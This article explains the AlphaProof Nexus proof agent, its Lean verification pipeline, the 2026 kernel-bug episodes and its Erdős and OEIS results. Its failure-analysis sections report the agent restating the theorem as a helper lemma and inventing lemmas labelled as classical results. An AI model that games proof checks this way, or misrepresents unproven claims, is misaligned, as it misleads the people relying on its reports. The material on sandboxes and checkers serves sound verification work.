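The last step is to repeat the argument. After r rounds, A + B contains at most 0.99^r of the numbers up to some very large limit. This share approaches zero as r grows, so its lower density is zero.

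A mathematician can read this in a few minutes, but a Lean proof has to spell out much that the prose skips, such as why the parts of a number above and below the cut still have only the digits 0 and 1. AlphaProof is well suited to proving statements like that. The rest of the argument depends on the idea of comparing 3^k with 4^m, and the agent's design leaves steps of that kind to the language model.

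### A shared pool of sketches

In agents A and B, a copy that makes a breakthrough can't tell the others. Agents C and D add a database of sketches, the population, which all the copies read from and write to. This is the part of the design that Tsoukalas and colleagues took from AlphaEvolve, the system that improves programs by imitating evolution. In agent D, ten copies of the model normally work on a problem at the same time. At the start the population contains only the original file. Each copy then repeats five steps:

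1. **Sampling.** The system picks one sketch as the parent, which the model will edit, and two others for inspiration.
2. **Building the prompt.** The prompt contains the parent's Lean code, its plan in ordinary language, and the results of AlphaProof's earlier attempts on the other two sketches. The system also adds an instruction at random, such as to break down the unsolved goals, combine earlier ideas, or try something completely new.
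3. **Editing.** The model works on the parent for one episode, within the limits of 90 edits and five AlphaProof calls.
4. **Validation.** If the new sketch compiles and the theorem is unchanged, the system collects every remaining `sorry` and sends the goals to AlphaProof. If AlphaProof proves them all, SafeVerify makes a final check and the search is over.
5. **Registration.** Otherwise the sketch joins the population with its gaps, along with a record of how AlphaProof did on each one.

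AlphaProof therefore tries every gap again when an episode ends, even if the model has used up its five calls. The copies don't wait for one another, so one may add a sketch that another picks up while a third is still in the middle of an episode.

The random instructions help keep the population varied, for example by making one copy combine earlier ideas and another ignore them. Without these instructions, ten copies of one model, all reading the same best sketch, would probably suggest similar next steps.

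Different sketches often lead to the same goal. For example, two copies working on #125 might both need the bound on the last k base-3 digits. Agent D caches every goal AlphaProof has proved or disproved for that problem. Before sending a new goal to AlphaProof, it computes a fingerprint from the goal's exact assumptions and conclusion and looks for a match in the cache. If it finds one, it reuses the stored proof or disproof.

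The fingerprints must match exactly. If one copy adds an unnecessary assumption to a lemma, the lemma's fingerprint is different and AlphaProof starts again from scratch. Removing irrelevant assumptions therefore has another benefit, because it makes two copies more likely to produce the same goal.

### Ranking unfinished proofs

Evolution needs a graded score, but Lean gives only a pass or a fail. Every sketch in the population compiles but still has gaps, so Lean's result cannot rank them.

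Counting the gaps would be a misleading way to compare proof sketches. The original file has a single `sorry`, which stands for the entire problem, so a sketch that reduces the problem to six routine lemmas, each with its own `sorry`, would score worse. A sketch's value depends on how hard its gaps are to fill, and nobody can measure that without filling them.

Agent D therefore uses a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank sketches from best to worst, seven at a time. The prompt instructs this rater to consider the overall strategy first, then the quality of the gaps. The strategy should extend to the whole theorem and should not depend on brute-force calculation. A sketch can leave a standard technical step for later, but one that leaves out the central insight gets a low rank, because its remaining gap is what the prompt calls a "miracle". The prompt also instructs the rater not to mark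 a sketch down just because AlphaProof failed on one of its goals.

Each ranking covers only seven sketches, while the population may contain many more. To combine the rankings, Tsoukalas and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce statistical model, which gives each sketch s a positive strength λ_s and treats a ranking as a series of draws. The chance that a sketch comes first is its strength divided by the total strength of the sketches in the comparison. The model then removes the winner and fills second place in the same way from the rest.

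If three sketches have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the strongest ranks first with probability 4/7. The sketch with strength 2 then ranks above the one with strength 1 with probability 2/3. The chance that all three appear in order of strength is therefore 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%, while the chance of the exact reverse order is about 5%. The system works backwards from the observed rankings to estimate the strengths that best account for them.

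It then converts each strength into an Elo score, on the scale that chess players use for ratings:

```
Elo = 1200 + 400 × log10(λ)
```

A sketch with strength 1 has a score of 1200, and each tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points. If two sketches are 200 points apart, the stronger one is 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, times as strong as the other. It should then rank above the weaker one with probability 3.16 / (3.16 + 1), or about 76%.

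A new sketch has few or no rankings, so the estimate also needs a starting assumption about how strengths vary. The team chose one that gives a sketch a one in ten chance of a strength above 9, or about 1580 Elo points. Under a simpler assumption the team rejected (an exponential distribution with mean 1), the chance would be about one in 8,000. The chosen assumption allows for rare, exceptional sketches and lets their scores climb quickly after a few good rankings.

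The system also chooses which seven sketches to compare. For each place, it randomly draws a plausible strength for every sketch, based on the rankings so far, and picks the sketch with the highest draw. This favors strong sketches and also uncertain ones, whose draws vary more. If a sketch is picked twice, the system fills the second place with one of the sketches whose strength is most uncertain. The raters therefore spend little time on sketches that have already done badly many times.

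The rating system measures only how highly Gemini Flash rates a sketch. A sketch can score well because its plan is clear and conventional, even if it depends on a false lemma, and another can score badly because its idea is unusual. Lean still checks every finished proof, which limits the damage from an inaccurate rating, but the search can still waste effort or neglect the one sketch that would have worked.

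### Choosing the next parent

If the system always picked the sketch with the highest score, all ten copies would soon be working on variations of one idea. If it picked at random, the ratings would be pointless. Agent D strikes a balance with a rule similar to the one that AlphaProof uses to choose branches in its tree. It first limits the choice to the 64 sketches with the highest Elo scores, and rescales those scores to a number q between 0 and 1. It then picks the sketch with the highest value of

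```
score = q + c × √V / (v + 1)
```

Here v is the number of times the system has picked this sketch, V is the total number of picks across all 64 sketches, and c is a constant that the team set to 0.2. The square root applies only to V. The second term is a bonus for rarely picked sketches. A sketch's bonus shrinks each time the system picks it and grows slowly while the system picks others.

Suppose the 64 sketches have had 100 visits in total, so √V = 10. Sketch X has the top rating and 30 visits, while sketch Y has a lower rating and three visits.

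| Sketch | q | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 30 | 0.2 × 10 / 31 = 0.065 | 1.065 |
| Y | 0.7 | 3 | 0.2 × 10 / 4 = 0.5 | 1.2 |

The system picks Y over X, although the raters prefer X. That visit lowers Y's score to about 1.10, which is still higher than X's. A second visit lowers it to about 1.04, which is below X's. So if the ratings stay the same, Y gets two more visits before the system returns to X.

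The bonus is largest for a sketch that the system has never picked. In this example it would be 0.2 × 10 / 1 = 2, so even the lowest-rated of the 64 would beat both X and Y if it had no visits. Once the 64 sketches have had a total of more than 100 visits, an unvisited sketch always beats every visited one. The ratings therefore mainly affect which sketches make the top 64 and which of those the system returns to after it has tried them all.

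The team chose c = 0.2 and the cut-off at 64 by trial and error. A larger c would spread the visits more evenly instead of concentrating them on the highest-rated candidates.

When the team ran agent D with one copy of the model instead of ten, it did worse than the basic agent, even though it still had AlphaProof, the ratings and the selection rule. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that drawing sketches from a database helps only when several copies work at once and use it to coordinate. The lone copy may have done worse because it loses momentum when the system moves it from one sketch to another, while agent A always continues with what it wrote last. With three or six copies, agent D solved the easier problems more cheaply than with ten, but did no better on the hardest ones.

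## Checking that the proof proves the stated theorem

AlphaProof Nexus uses SafeVerify, an open-source program, for the final check of a finished proof. Lean has already compiled the file by then, but compiling shows only that the file is valid Lean code. The file may no longer prove the theorem the search started with.

For example, this file compiles without a warning:

```lean
axiom helper : ∀ n : Nat, n = 5

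theorem all_five (n : Nat) : n = 5 := helper n
```

The first line declares an axiom that every natural number equals 5, and the theorem follows immediately. Lean allows this because mathematicians sometimes want to know what follows from an extra assumption.

A human author who wants a correct proof has no reason to write a file that passes the check without proving the theorem, but an automated search keeps whatever passes. Tsoukalas and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 episodes on each of the 353 Erdős entries, or up to about a million in all. If the final check had a loophole that turned up once in 100,000 episodes, it could have produced about as many false successes as the nine real ones.

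The team also saw the agent avoid the hard part of problems. In a sample of problems it failed to solve, the best-rated sketches often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which reworded the theorem slightly and ended in `sorry`, despite instructions in the prompt not to do this. The team found that other sketches relied on lemmas the agent had made up but described as established results. These lemmas also ended in `sorry`, so Lean flagged the gaps.

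### The four steps of the final check

Lean runs code while it compiles a file, which is how tactics work, so a submission could in principle alter other files on the machine, including Mathlib or the problem statement. A careful checker therefore takes only the source text from the agent and compiles it with an untouched copy of Lean and Mathlib. LeanEval, a benchmark from Lean's developers, does this by placing the submitted proof files in a fresh copy of the problem and ignoring the rest of the submission.

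A compiled Lean file is a list of declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems). The kernel normally checks each one, but Lean also permits metaprogramming (code that writes other Lean code), which can add a declaration without the kernel checking it. The checker therefore rebuilds the list by sending every declaration through a fresh kernel. It does this before comparing anything, so that the later steps don't rely on a list that the submission may have altered.

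The checker compares the submission with its own trusted copy of the problem. The submission must contain a theorem with the same name and exactly the same statement, in the kernel's basic language. The definitions must match too. In Erdős problem #125, for instance, the question is whether a certain set has positive `lowerDensity`. Without a check on definitions, a submission could redefine `lowerDensity` to be zero for every set, leave the theorem's text unchanged, and prove the answer "no" in one line.

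**Allow only three axioms.** Lean's standard axioms are:

- `propext`, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other;
- `Quot.sound`, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction;
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any collection that has one.

Ordinary mathematics uses all three. The check rejects any other axiom, including `helper` in the example above and the axiom that Lean records for each `sorry`. It also rejects `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running a compiled program. The kernel never checks a full proof of such a claim, so a reader would have to trust Lean's compiler as well.

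A proof's list of axioms can change without tampering. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that depends on two of the three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on all three in Lean 4.36.0, because Lean's own library changed a proof that the theorem relies on.

The four steps take the trusted copy as given, so they can't detect a misformalized problem. They also can't detect an uninformative answer when a problem requires the agent to supply one, as #125 does. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, has a page for a newer checker, *Comparator*. The page warns that a solver could give the conjecture itself as the answer. This would pass every step but be as uninformative as answering "the smallest number with this property" when asked to find that number, so a person has to check the answer.

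### Keeping the agent away from the checker

AlphaProof Nexus's language model edits marked parts of one file. The agents that Adamczewski tested on the OEIS conjectures for the research group Epoch AI had much more freedom, including a command line on the machine where they worked. They could have changed Mathlib, the Lean installation or the problem file. Adamczewski therefore split each attempt across three containers, which are sealed-off environments on a computer, and gave none of them network access:

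1. The agent works on its proof in the first container. Only the Lean source leaves it.
2. The second has a clean copy of Lean and compiles the source. If the submission runs harmful code at this stage, the code can't reach the program that gives the verdict.
3. The third compiles Epoch AI's own copy of the problem and runs SafeVerify on the two compiled files.

An agent can change its own copy of Mathlib, but a proof that relies on those changes won't be accepted. This safeguard still depends on the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between containers.

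### SafeVerify and Comparator

The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. It does the same job as SafeVerify but handles more of the process itself:

| | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Two compiled files | The source of the problem and the solution |
| Compiling | The user does it beforehand | Comparator does it in a sandbox |
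| Compiled files | Loads them directly | Exports their contents first, also in a sandbox |
| Second kernel | None | Optional |

Loading compiled files directly is risky because Lean copies them straight into memory, where a malicious file could interfere with the checker. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, SafeVerify also does not replay imported libraries unless the user modifies it, and does not protect against code that runs during compilation. Epoch AI's separate containers make up for much of this.

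Comparator also requires the user to trust the problem file and everything it imports. The user must not have compiled the submission on the same machine beforehand, because compiling it could already have altered the problem file. The sandbox, operating system and hardware must work properly.

Adamczewski tested how much the choice of checker matters by running Comparator on all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions for the 492 OEIS conjectures. SafeVerify had accepted 147 solutions. Comparator did not confirm five of these, because the conjectures' Lean statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two others that SafeVerify had rejected only after running out of computing resources. This reduced the total to 144 and the model's score from 30% to 29%.

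Adamczewski traces none of the seven differences to cheating by the model, which is reassuring about SafeVerify. But both programs use Lean's official kernel, so if it has a bug, both could accept a false proof.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

*Riemann con leche*, a personal account by a Lean developer (Breitner, 2026), reports that developers had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel before 2026. That changed when AI models became good at finding such bugs.

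On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every other theorem follows. According to the Lean release notes, the danger was limited because an attacker's code had to run in the same process as the kernel, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted it.

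*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains how the false proof got through. The official kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of complicated definition. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs about a week earlier, but Kumar's copy was out of date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the kernel bug on 28 July. The Lean notes on the fix acknowledge that Comparator by itself gave no protection in this case.

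Lawrence Paulson (2026), who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura's report, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search for more bugs in the official kernel, and nanoda caught every bug the AI found. But those bugs came from a deliberate search, and the Lean release notes describe another false proof that both kernels accepted.

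Nobody is likely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident, because doing so requires metaprogramming that sends a malformed definition directly to the kernel. Lean's usual route would have rejected the definition. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked.

The AlphaProof Nexus proofs date from before these fixes, and SafeVerify would not have caught an exploit of the Collatz bug. There is still little reason to suspect one, because the code for it would be visible in the published files, and the team also wrote some of the proofs, including the one for #125, in ordinary language that a mathematician can follow without Lean.

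Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command, introduced in October, that can recheck a project with four kernels besides the official one. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is somewhat circular. Con-leche could also go wrong if Lean's compiler has a bug, so the developers made a version in Rust, a programming language with a different compiler. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

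### What "checked in Lean" means

In the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, considers Lean code important evidence once somebody has checked whether its statement matches the one in the paper, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the permitted axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. Some people take the phrase in the post's title to mean that a theorem is certainly correct, while others think that kernel bugs and AI's tendency to game its tests make it almost worthless.

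The mismatch can be much larger than a mistranslated condition. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper with a Lean file could easily assume the file proves more than it does.

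Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If one of them were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

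Even compiling a proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Artificial Wasteland, a small website, checked 26 of its own Lean files against the four questions. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

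### A checklist for readers

Some of these checks need only modest experience with Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) reports that about ten hours of classes were enough to check confidently that AI had translated Taylor's own papers correctly. Someone outside the papers' field would find the translation harder to check.

1. **Find the main theorem.** Compare the Lean statement with the claim in the paper, including every condition. If the paper claims several results, count them: the AlphaProof Nexus repository contains 38 OEIS proofs, although the paper reports 44.
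2. **Read the definitions.** Follow each term in the statement back to Mathlib. If there are too many definitions to read, find out who has read them.
3. **Get the statement from somewhere else.** A copy from Formal Conjectures, or one written by a specialist, is safer than the copy that comes with the proof.
4. **Compile the source yourself.** Use a sandbox and the version of Lean that the project specifies, and ignore any compiled files in the repository.
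5. **Run Comparator with a second kernel.** Update both kernels first, since the Collatz "disproof" got past an old copy of nanoda.
6. **List the axioms.** There should be none beyond the standard three.
7. **Look at any answer the solver filled in.** It should be a plain `True` or `False`, or an explicit number or formula, and not the question in other words.

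## Judging the results: nine Erdős entries and 44 sequence conjectures

A proof can pass every check and still settle only a side question, or one that an old paper had nearly answered. Detecting this requires comparing the result with the problem's history. Much of that comparison is public for the Erdős entries, because Tsoukalas and colleagues posted most of their solutions on the forum on Thomas Bloom's website, where other mathematicians commented on them.

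| Entry | Posed | Question | Answer | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | If no member of an infinite set divides the sum of two larger members, can the set still have at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to every large N? | Yes | Build the set from blocks that are far apart, and control remainders |
| 12(ii) | 1970 | Is there a c > 0 such that every set of this kind has fewer than N^(1−c) members up to N, for infinitely many N? | No | The same, with denser blocks |
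| 26 (variant) | 1995 | If the reciprocals of a sequence add up to infinity, can adding some k to every term make the terms' multiples cover 99% of the integers, or any other share below 100%? | No | Make almost all the shifted terms multiples of one prime |
| 125 | 1996 | Does A + B, from the base-3 and base-4 digit sets, have positive lower density? | No | Gaps recur at larger and larger scales |
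| 138 (variant) | 1981 | Does the difference between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit? | Yes | Extend a colouring one number at a time |
| 152 | 1994 | Does the number of isolated sums of a Sidon set grow without limit as the set gets larger? | Yes | Count pairs of sums that are 1, 2 or 3 apart |
| 741(i) | 1994 | If A + A has positive upper density, can one split A into two parts that each have this property too? | Yes | Divide A into alternating, ever longer blocks |
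| 741(ii) | 1994 | Is there a set A whose members and their pairwise sums include every positive integer, but which nobody can split into two parts whose sums both have bounded gaps? | Yes | Leave one usable number inside each of a series of long gaps |
| 846 | 1992 | If any n points of an infinite set in the plane include at least εn with no three on a line, is the set a finite union of sets with no three on a line? | No | Turn pairs of numbers into points |

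### What the nine entries settle

The nine entries belong to seven numbered problems and amount to at most eight separate results, because 12(i) follows from 12(ii). The proof of 12(ii) constructs a set with at least N^(1−ε) members up to N, for any ε above zero and all large enough N. Setting ε = 1/4 gives N^(3/4), which is more than √N, as 12(i) requires. The agent proved both because Formal Conjectures states them as two theorems. Problem #12 also has a third part, still open, which asks whether the reciprocals of such a set can add up to infinity. The team expects it to be difficult.

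Two of the entries are variants of the numbered problems. The main question in #138 is whether W(k)^(1/k) grows without limit, where W(k) is the van der Waerden number defined below. The agent answered another question Erdős asked about the same numbers.

Erdős asked in #26 whether there is always a shift k that makes almost every integer a multiple of a shifted term, and Ruzsa had already answered no with a simple counterexample. The variant, which Adamczewski and Bloom credit to Tenenbaum, asks only whether a shift can bring the share of such integers as close to 100% as one likes. This weaker claim is harder to refute, so the agent's counterexample is a stronger result than Ruzsa's.

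Adamczewski and Bloom count problems #26, #125, #152 and #846 as unambiguously resolved, and #12 and #138 as still open. The website also marks #741 as solved, although its first part is still open if "density" means lower density. Excluding #26, whose original question Ruzsa had settled, the agent closed four open problems: #125, #152, #846 and, on the accepted reading, #741.

### The proof of #138

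Colour each of the numbers from 1 to N red or blue. If N is large enough, then some k equally spaced numbers must have the same colour, whatever colours we choose. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which this is true. For instance, W(3) = 9, and this colouring of the first eight numbers has no three equally spaced numbers of one colour:

```
1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
R  R  B  B  R  R  B  B
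```

The agent proved that consecutive van der Waerden numbers satisfy W(k+1) ≥ W(k) + k, so the difference between them grows without limit.

The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers from 1 to W(k) − 1 that has no k equally spaced numbers of one colour. Such a colouring exists because W(k) is the smallest n for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to n has k equally spaced numbers of one colour. The aim is to colour k more numbers, up to W(k) + k − 1, without creating k + 1 equally spaced numbers of one colour.

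Take the new numbers in order. Colour each one red, unless that would complete a red progression of k + 1 equally spaced numbers, in which case colour it blue. This fails only if some new number n would complete a red progression and also a blue one. Suppose it does:

- The red progression leading to n has some spacing d, so n − d, n − 2d, ..., n − kd are all red.
- The blue progression has some spacing e, so n − e, n − 2e, ..., n − ke are all blue.

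The k red numbers cannot all belong to the original colouring, which has no such progression. The largest of them, n − d, must therefore be one of the new numbers. There are only k new numbers and n is also one of them, so d is at most k − 1. For the same reason, e is at most k − 1.

Now consider the number n − de. It is e steps down the red progression, and e is less than k, so it is red. It is also d steps down the blue progression, so it is blue. No number has both colours, so the procedure never fails. This gives a colouring of the first W(k) + k − 1 numbers with no k + 1 equally spaced numbers of one colour, which means that W(k+1) is larger than W(k) + k − 1. ∎

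In the example with k = 3, the procedure colours 9, 10 and 11 red. The 11 coloured numbers contain no four equally spaced numbers of the same colour, so W(4) is at least 12.

The true value of W(4) is 35, so the bound is far from tight. Adding up the differences shows only that W(k) grows at least about as fast as k²/2, and mathematicians already knew that it grows at least exponentially. The agent's proof adds a lower bound on each individual difference. This rules out consecutive terms that are close together, which a sequence can have even if it grows exponentially overall.

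On the forum, Bloom pointed out that the argument extends easily to different target lengths for the two colours. If W(k, l) is the smallest N that forces k equally spaced red numbers or l equally spaced blue ones, then W(k+1, l+1) ≥ W(k, l) + min(k, l). Bloom also asked what the method could prove with more than two colours.

The main question is much harder. When a problem number covered several questions, Adamczewski and Bloom picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem. For #138 they chose the growth of W(k)^(1/k), and none of the five AIs they tested solved it.

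### Problem #125 in numbers

In #125, A is the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B is the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The proof cuts the members of A at a power of 3 and the members of B at a nearby power of 4. The powers 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256 are close enough for a first step.

Write a member of A as 243a′ + r, where r comes from its last five digits. The largest possible r is 11111 in base 3, or 121. Similarly, write a member of B as 256b′ + s, where s comes from the last four digits and is at most 1111 in base 4, or 85. Their sum is

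```
243 × (a′ + b′)  +  (13b′ + r + s)
```

The term 13b′ is the cost of using two powers that are not equal.

When N₀ = 2, any sum below 2 × 243 = 486 has a′ + b′ equal to 0 or 1. The paper uses the loose bound b′ ≤ N₀, so the second bracket is at most 26 + 121 + 85 = 232 and can take at most 233 values. With two choices for a′ + b′, there are at most 2 × 233 = 466 sums among the 486 numbers. The share has fallen to 233/243 of its previous value, or about 0.96.

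The next step starts from N₀ = 486, so the mismatch between the powers now counts up to 486 times. With 243 and 256, it would come to 13 × 486 = 6,318, far more than the length of a block. Even 3^53 and 4^42, which differ by only about 0.2%, are not close enough. The first pair that works is 3^665 and 4^527, which both have 318 digits and differ by about 0.004%. They give a factor of about 0.85, which lowers the bound on the share to about 82%.

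Each further step needs a closer pair of powers, and Dirichlet's theorem guarantees that one exists. The proof requires each step to reduce the bound only by a factor of 0.99. At that rate, the bound takes 459 steps to fall below 1%, which happens at a number far too large to write out. The true share may fall sooner, since these are only upper limits.

Mathematicians had shown that the lower density of A + B was at most about 0.696. The agent proved that it is zero by finding special scales at which the share of integers in A + B is small. The share could rise again between these scales. As commenters on the forum pointed out, A + B might have density zero, or it might have a positive upper density, in which case it has no natural density.

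### How new the other answers were

**Problem #12** has the longest history. Erdős and Sárközy posed it in 1970, and at least three later papers made partial progress.

The agent built its set from narrow blocks of integers, each far beyond the one before. Each block has its own odd prime that divides every member of the block. All members of later blocks leave remainder 1 when divided by that prime.

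Suppose a belongs to the block whose prime is 5, and b and c are larger members of the set. If b is in a later block, it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, and c leaves remainder 0 or 1, so b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2. Since a is a multiple of 5, it cannot divide b + c. If b and c are both in the same block as a, then b + c is more than 2a, and the block is narrow enough that b + c is less than 3a, so a cannot divide it.

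The agent's own proof includes an unnecessary step in the second case. To rule out b + c = 2a, it fills each block with numbers of which no three are equally spaced, and for 12(ii) it uses a construction by Behrend to make such sets dense. But b + c is always greater than 2a when b and c are both larger than a. Lean accepts the proof anyway because it checks only that a proof is valid, not that every step is needed.

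After the team posted the solutions, someone noticed that a minor change to a construction in the 1970 paper that posed both questions also answers them. The result is therefore less deep than you might expect for a problem that had been open for 56 years, but several mathematicians had worked on the problem and missed this change.

**Problem #846** has the clearest overlap with other work. The agent's construction takes a rapidly growing sequence of numbers and turns each pair x, y into the point (x + y, x² + xy + y²). The three pairs formed from any three of these numbers give points on a line. For example, 1, 2 and 4 give (3, 7), (5, 21) and (6, 28), which lie on a line of slope 7. Because the sequence grows so fast, no other three points lie on a line.

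This turns a question about points into one about graphs, with the numbers as vertices and the pairs as edges. Three points lie on a line exactly when their edges form a triangle. Any graph with n edges has a triangle-free subgraph with at least n/2 edges, so any n points include at least n/2 with no three on a line. But by Ramsey's theorem, dividing the edges of an infinite complete graph into finitely many classes always leaves a triangle in one class. The points therefore cannot be a finite union of sets with no three on a line.

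An internal OpenAI model found the result independently. Forum commenters noted that it follows from a projection argument published by Reiher, Rödl and Sales in 2024. The agent still had to find a proof, but mathematicians could have had this answer earlier if someone had made the connection.

For **the variant of #26**, the agent used the Chinese remainder theorem, as Ruzsa's counterexample to the original question does, but with extra conditions. The theorem lets one choose a number with prescribed remainders for several primes at once. For any shift k, the multiples of the early terms cover at most 10% of the integers, and those of one middle block at most 20%. After the shift, all later terms are multiples of a single prime that is at least 29, so their multiples cover at most 1/29. The total is about 33%, below the 75% allowed by the theorem being proved.

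The paper mentions no earlier solution to the other two problems, #152 and #741. Problem #152 concerns Sidon sets, in which different pairs always have different sums. One example is {1, 2, 5, 11}, whose sums, including each number added to itself, are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 12, 13, 16 and 22. Of these, 10, 16 and 22 are isolated, meaning that neither neighbouring integer is also a sum.

The agent proved that a Sidon set with n members has at least (n² − 100n − 16)/16 isolated sums. The formula is useful only for n above 100, but for n = 1,000 it guarantees 56,249 isolated sums out of 500,500. The proof compares how often two sums, or two differences, are 1, 2 or 3 apart. Most of the terms cancel, leaving, apart from a small correction,

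```
16 × (isolated sums) + 100n  ≥  8 × (all sums) − 3 × (all differences)
```

A Sidon set has at least n²/2 sums and at most n² differences, so the right-hand side is at least 4n² − 3n² = n². The steps are elementary, but finding inequalities that cancel so neatly takes some skill.

Problem #741(ii) has a simple construction. For each k, let P = 100^k. The set leaves out every number from about 5.5P to 11P + k, except for 10P. If two numbers in the set have a sum between 11P and 11P + k, the larger is at least 5.5P, so it must be 10P. However the set is split in two, only one part contains 10P, so the other part has no sums in that range, which gets longer as k grows.

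The solution to Problem #741(i) splits A into two parts by assigning them alternating blocks, each much longer than everything before it. At the end of a block, one part contains nearly all of the recent members of A, so it has many sums there. The other part has many sums at the end of the next block. This is enough for upper density, which only requires a set to be large at infinitely many scales. Lower density requires both parts to have many sums at every large scale, so the method does not help with the lower-density version.

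A lack of known earlier solutions is weak evidence that none exists. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who tried another Google DeepMind system, Aletheia, on Erdős problems, warn that the label "open" on Bloom's website does not always reflect the literature. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, Terence Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem #281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of a language model solving an open problem. Someone then found an earlier solution, and the entry moved to a different section of Tao's wiki on AI contributions to Erdős problems. The wiki also lists the results from AlphaProof Nexus.

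### What the failed attempts looked like

Some of the failed sketches the team read restated the theorem as a helper lemma, and others relied on invented results. The team does not report how many sketches it read or how often each fault occurred.

This made-up sketch for #125 restates the theorem as a lemma:

```lean
lemma key_step : (A + B).lowerDensity = 0 := by
  sorry

theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(False) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
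  constructor
  · intro h
    exact False.elim h
  · intro h
    rw [key_step] at h
    exact lt_irrefl _ h
```

The file compiles, has a complete proof of the main theorem, and contains only one `sorry`. But `key_step` is the original problem in slightly different words. A reader can spot this by asking whether the lemma is any easier than the theorem. Here each follows from the other in a line or two, so the sketch has made no progress.

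The same pattern appeared early in the successful run on #125. At first, the only goal AlphaProof could not prove was that A + B has lower density zero, which is the whole problem. The model then replaced it with smaller claims, including one that powers of 3 and 4 come arbitrarily close and another about the gaps at those scales. Restating the theorem can therefore be a harmless step toward a proof, although it is a bad place to stop.

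An invented theorem might look like an ordinary citation:

```lean
-- This is a classical result on sums of digit sets.
lemma digit_set_gaps : ... := by
  sorry
```

Lean ignores the comment and records only that the lemma has no proof. The reader has to search for the theorem and check that its conditions match.

A lemma without a proof may still be a real theorem. Many real theorems are not in Mathlib, and an agent that needs one has to prove it in Lean first. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model can therefore have a correct argument and still fail. Lean gives the same warning for a sketch that relies on a real theorem, which may be close to a proof, and for one that relies on an invented theorem, which may be worthless.

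Such sketches got the highest ratings even though the rating prompt includes an instruction to penalise a missing central insight. The ratings only compare sketches of the same problem, so one sketch comes first even if all of them are bad. An invented lemma may also escape the penalty, because the prompt allows gaps for standard results and the agent has labelled the lemma as one.

Both faults leave a `sorry`, so neither could have produced a false entry among the nine successes.

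### Two of the OEIS proofs

Outsiders can check only 38 of the agent's 44 OEIS proofs, because the public repository lacks the other six. The paper gives two of the proofs in ordinary language.

The first concerns sequence A051293, which counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, ..., n} whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The conjecture is a formula for how the count grows:

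```
(2^(n+1) / n) × (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵ + smaller terms)
```

The paper gives the date of the conjecture as 2002 in one place and 2022 in another.

The average of k integers is an integer exactly when k divides their sum. If the sums of all k-element subsets were spread evenly over the possible remainders, one subset in k would have an integer average. We can therefore estimate the total by dividing the number of subsets of each size k by k and adding the results. For n = 4, the estimate is 4/1 + 6/2 + 4/3 + 1/4, or about 8.6, and the true count is 8.

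The rest of the proof has two parts:

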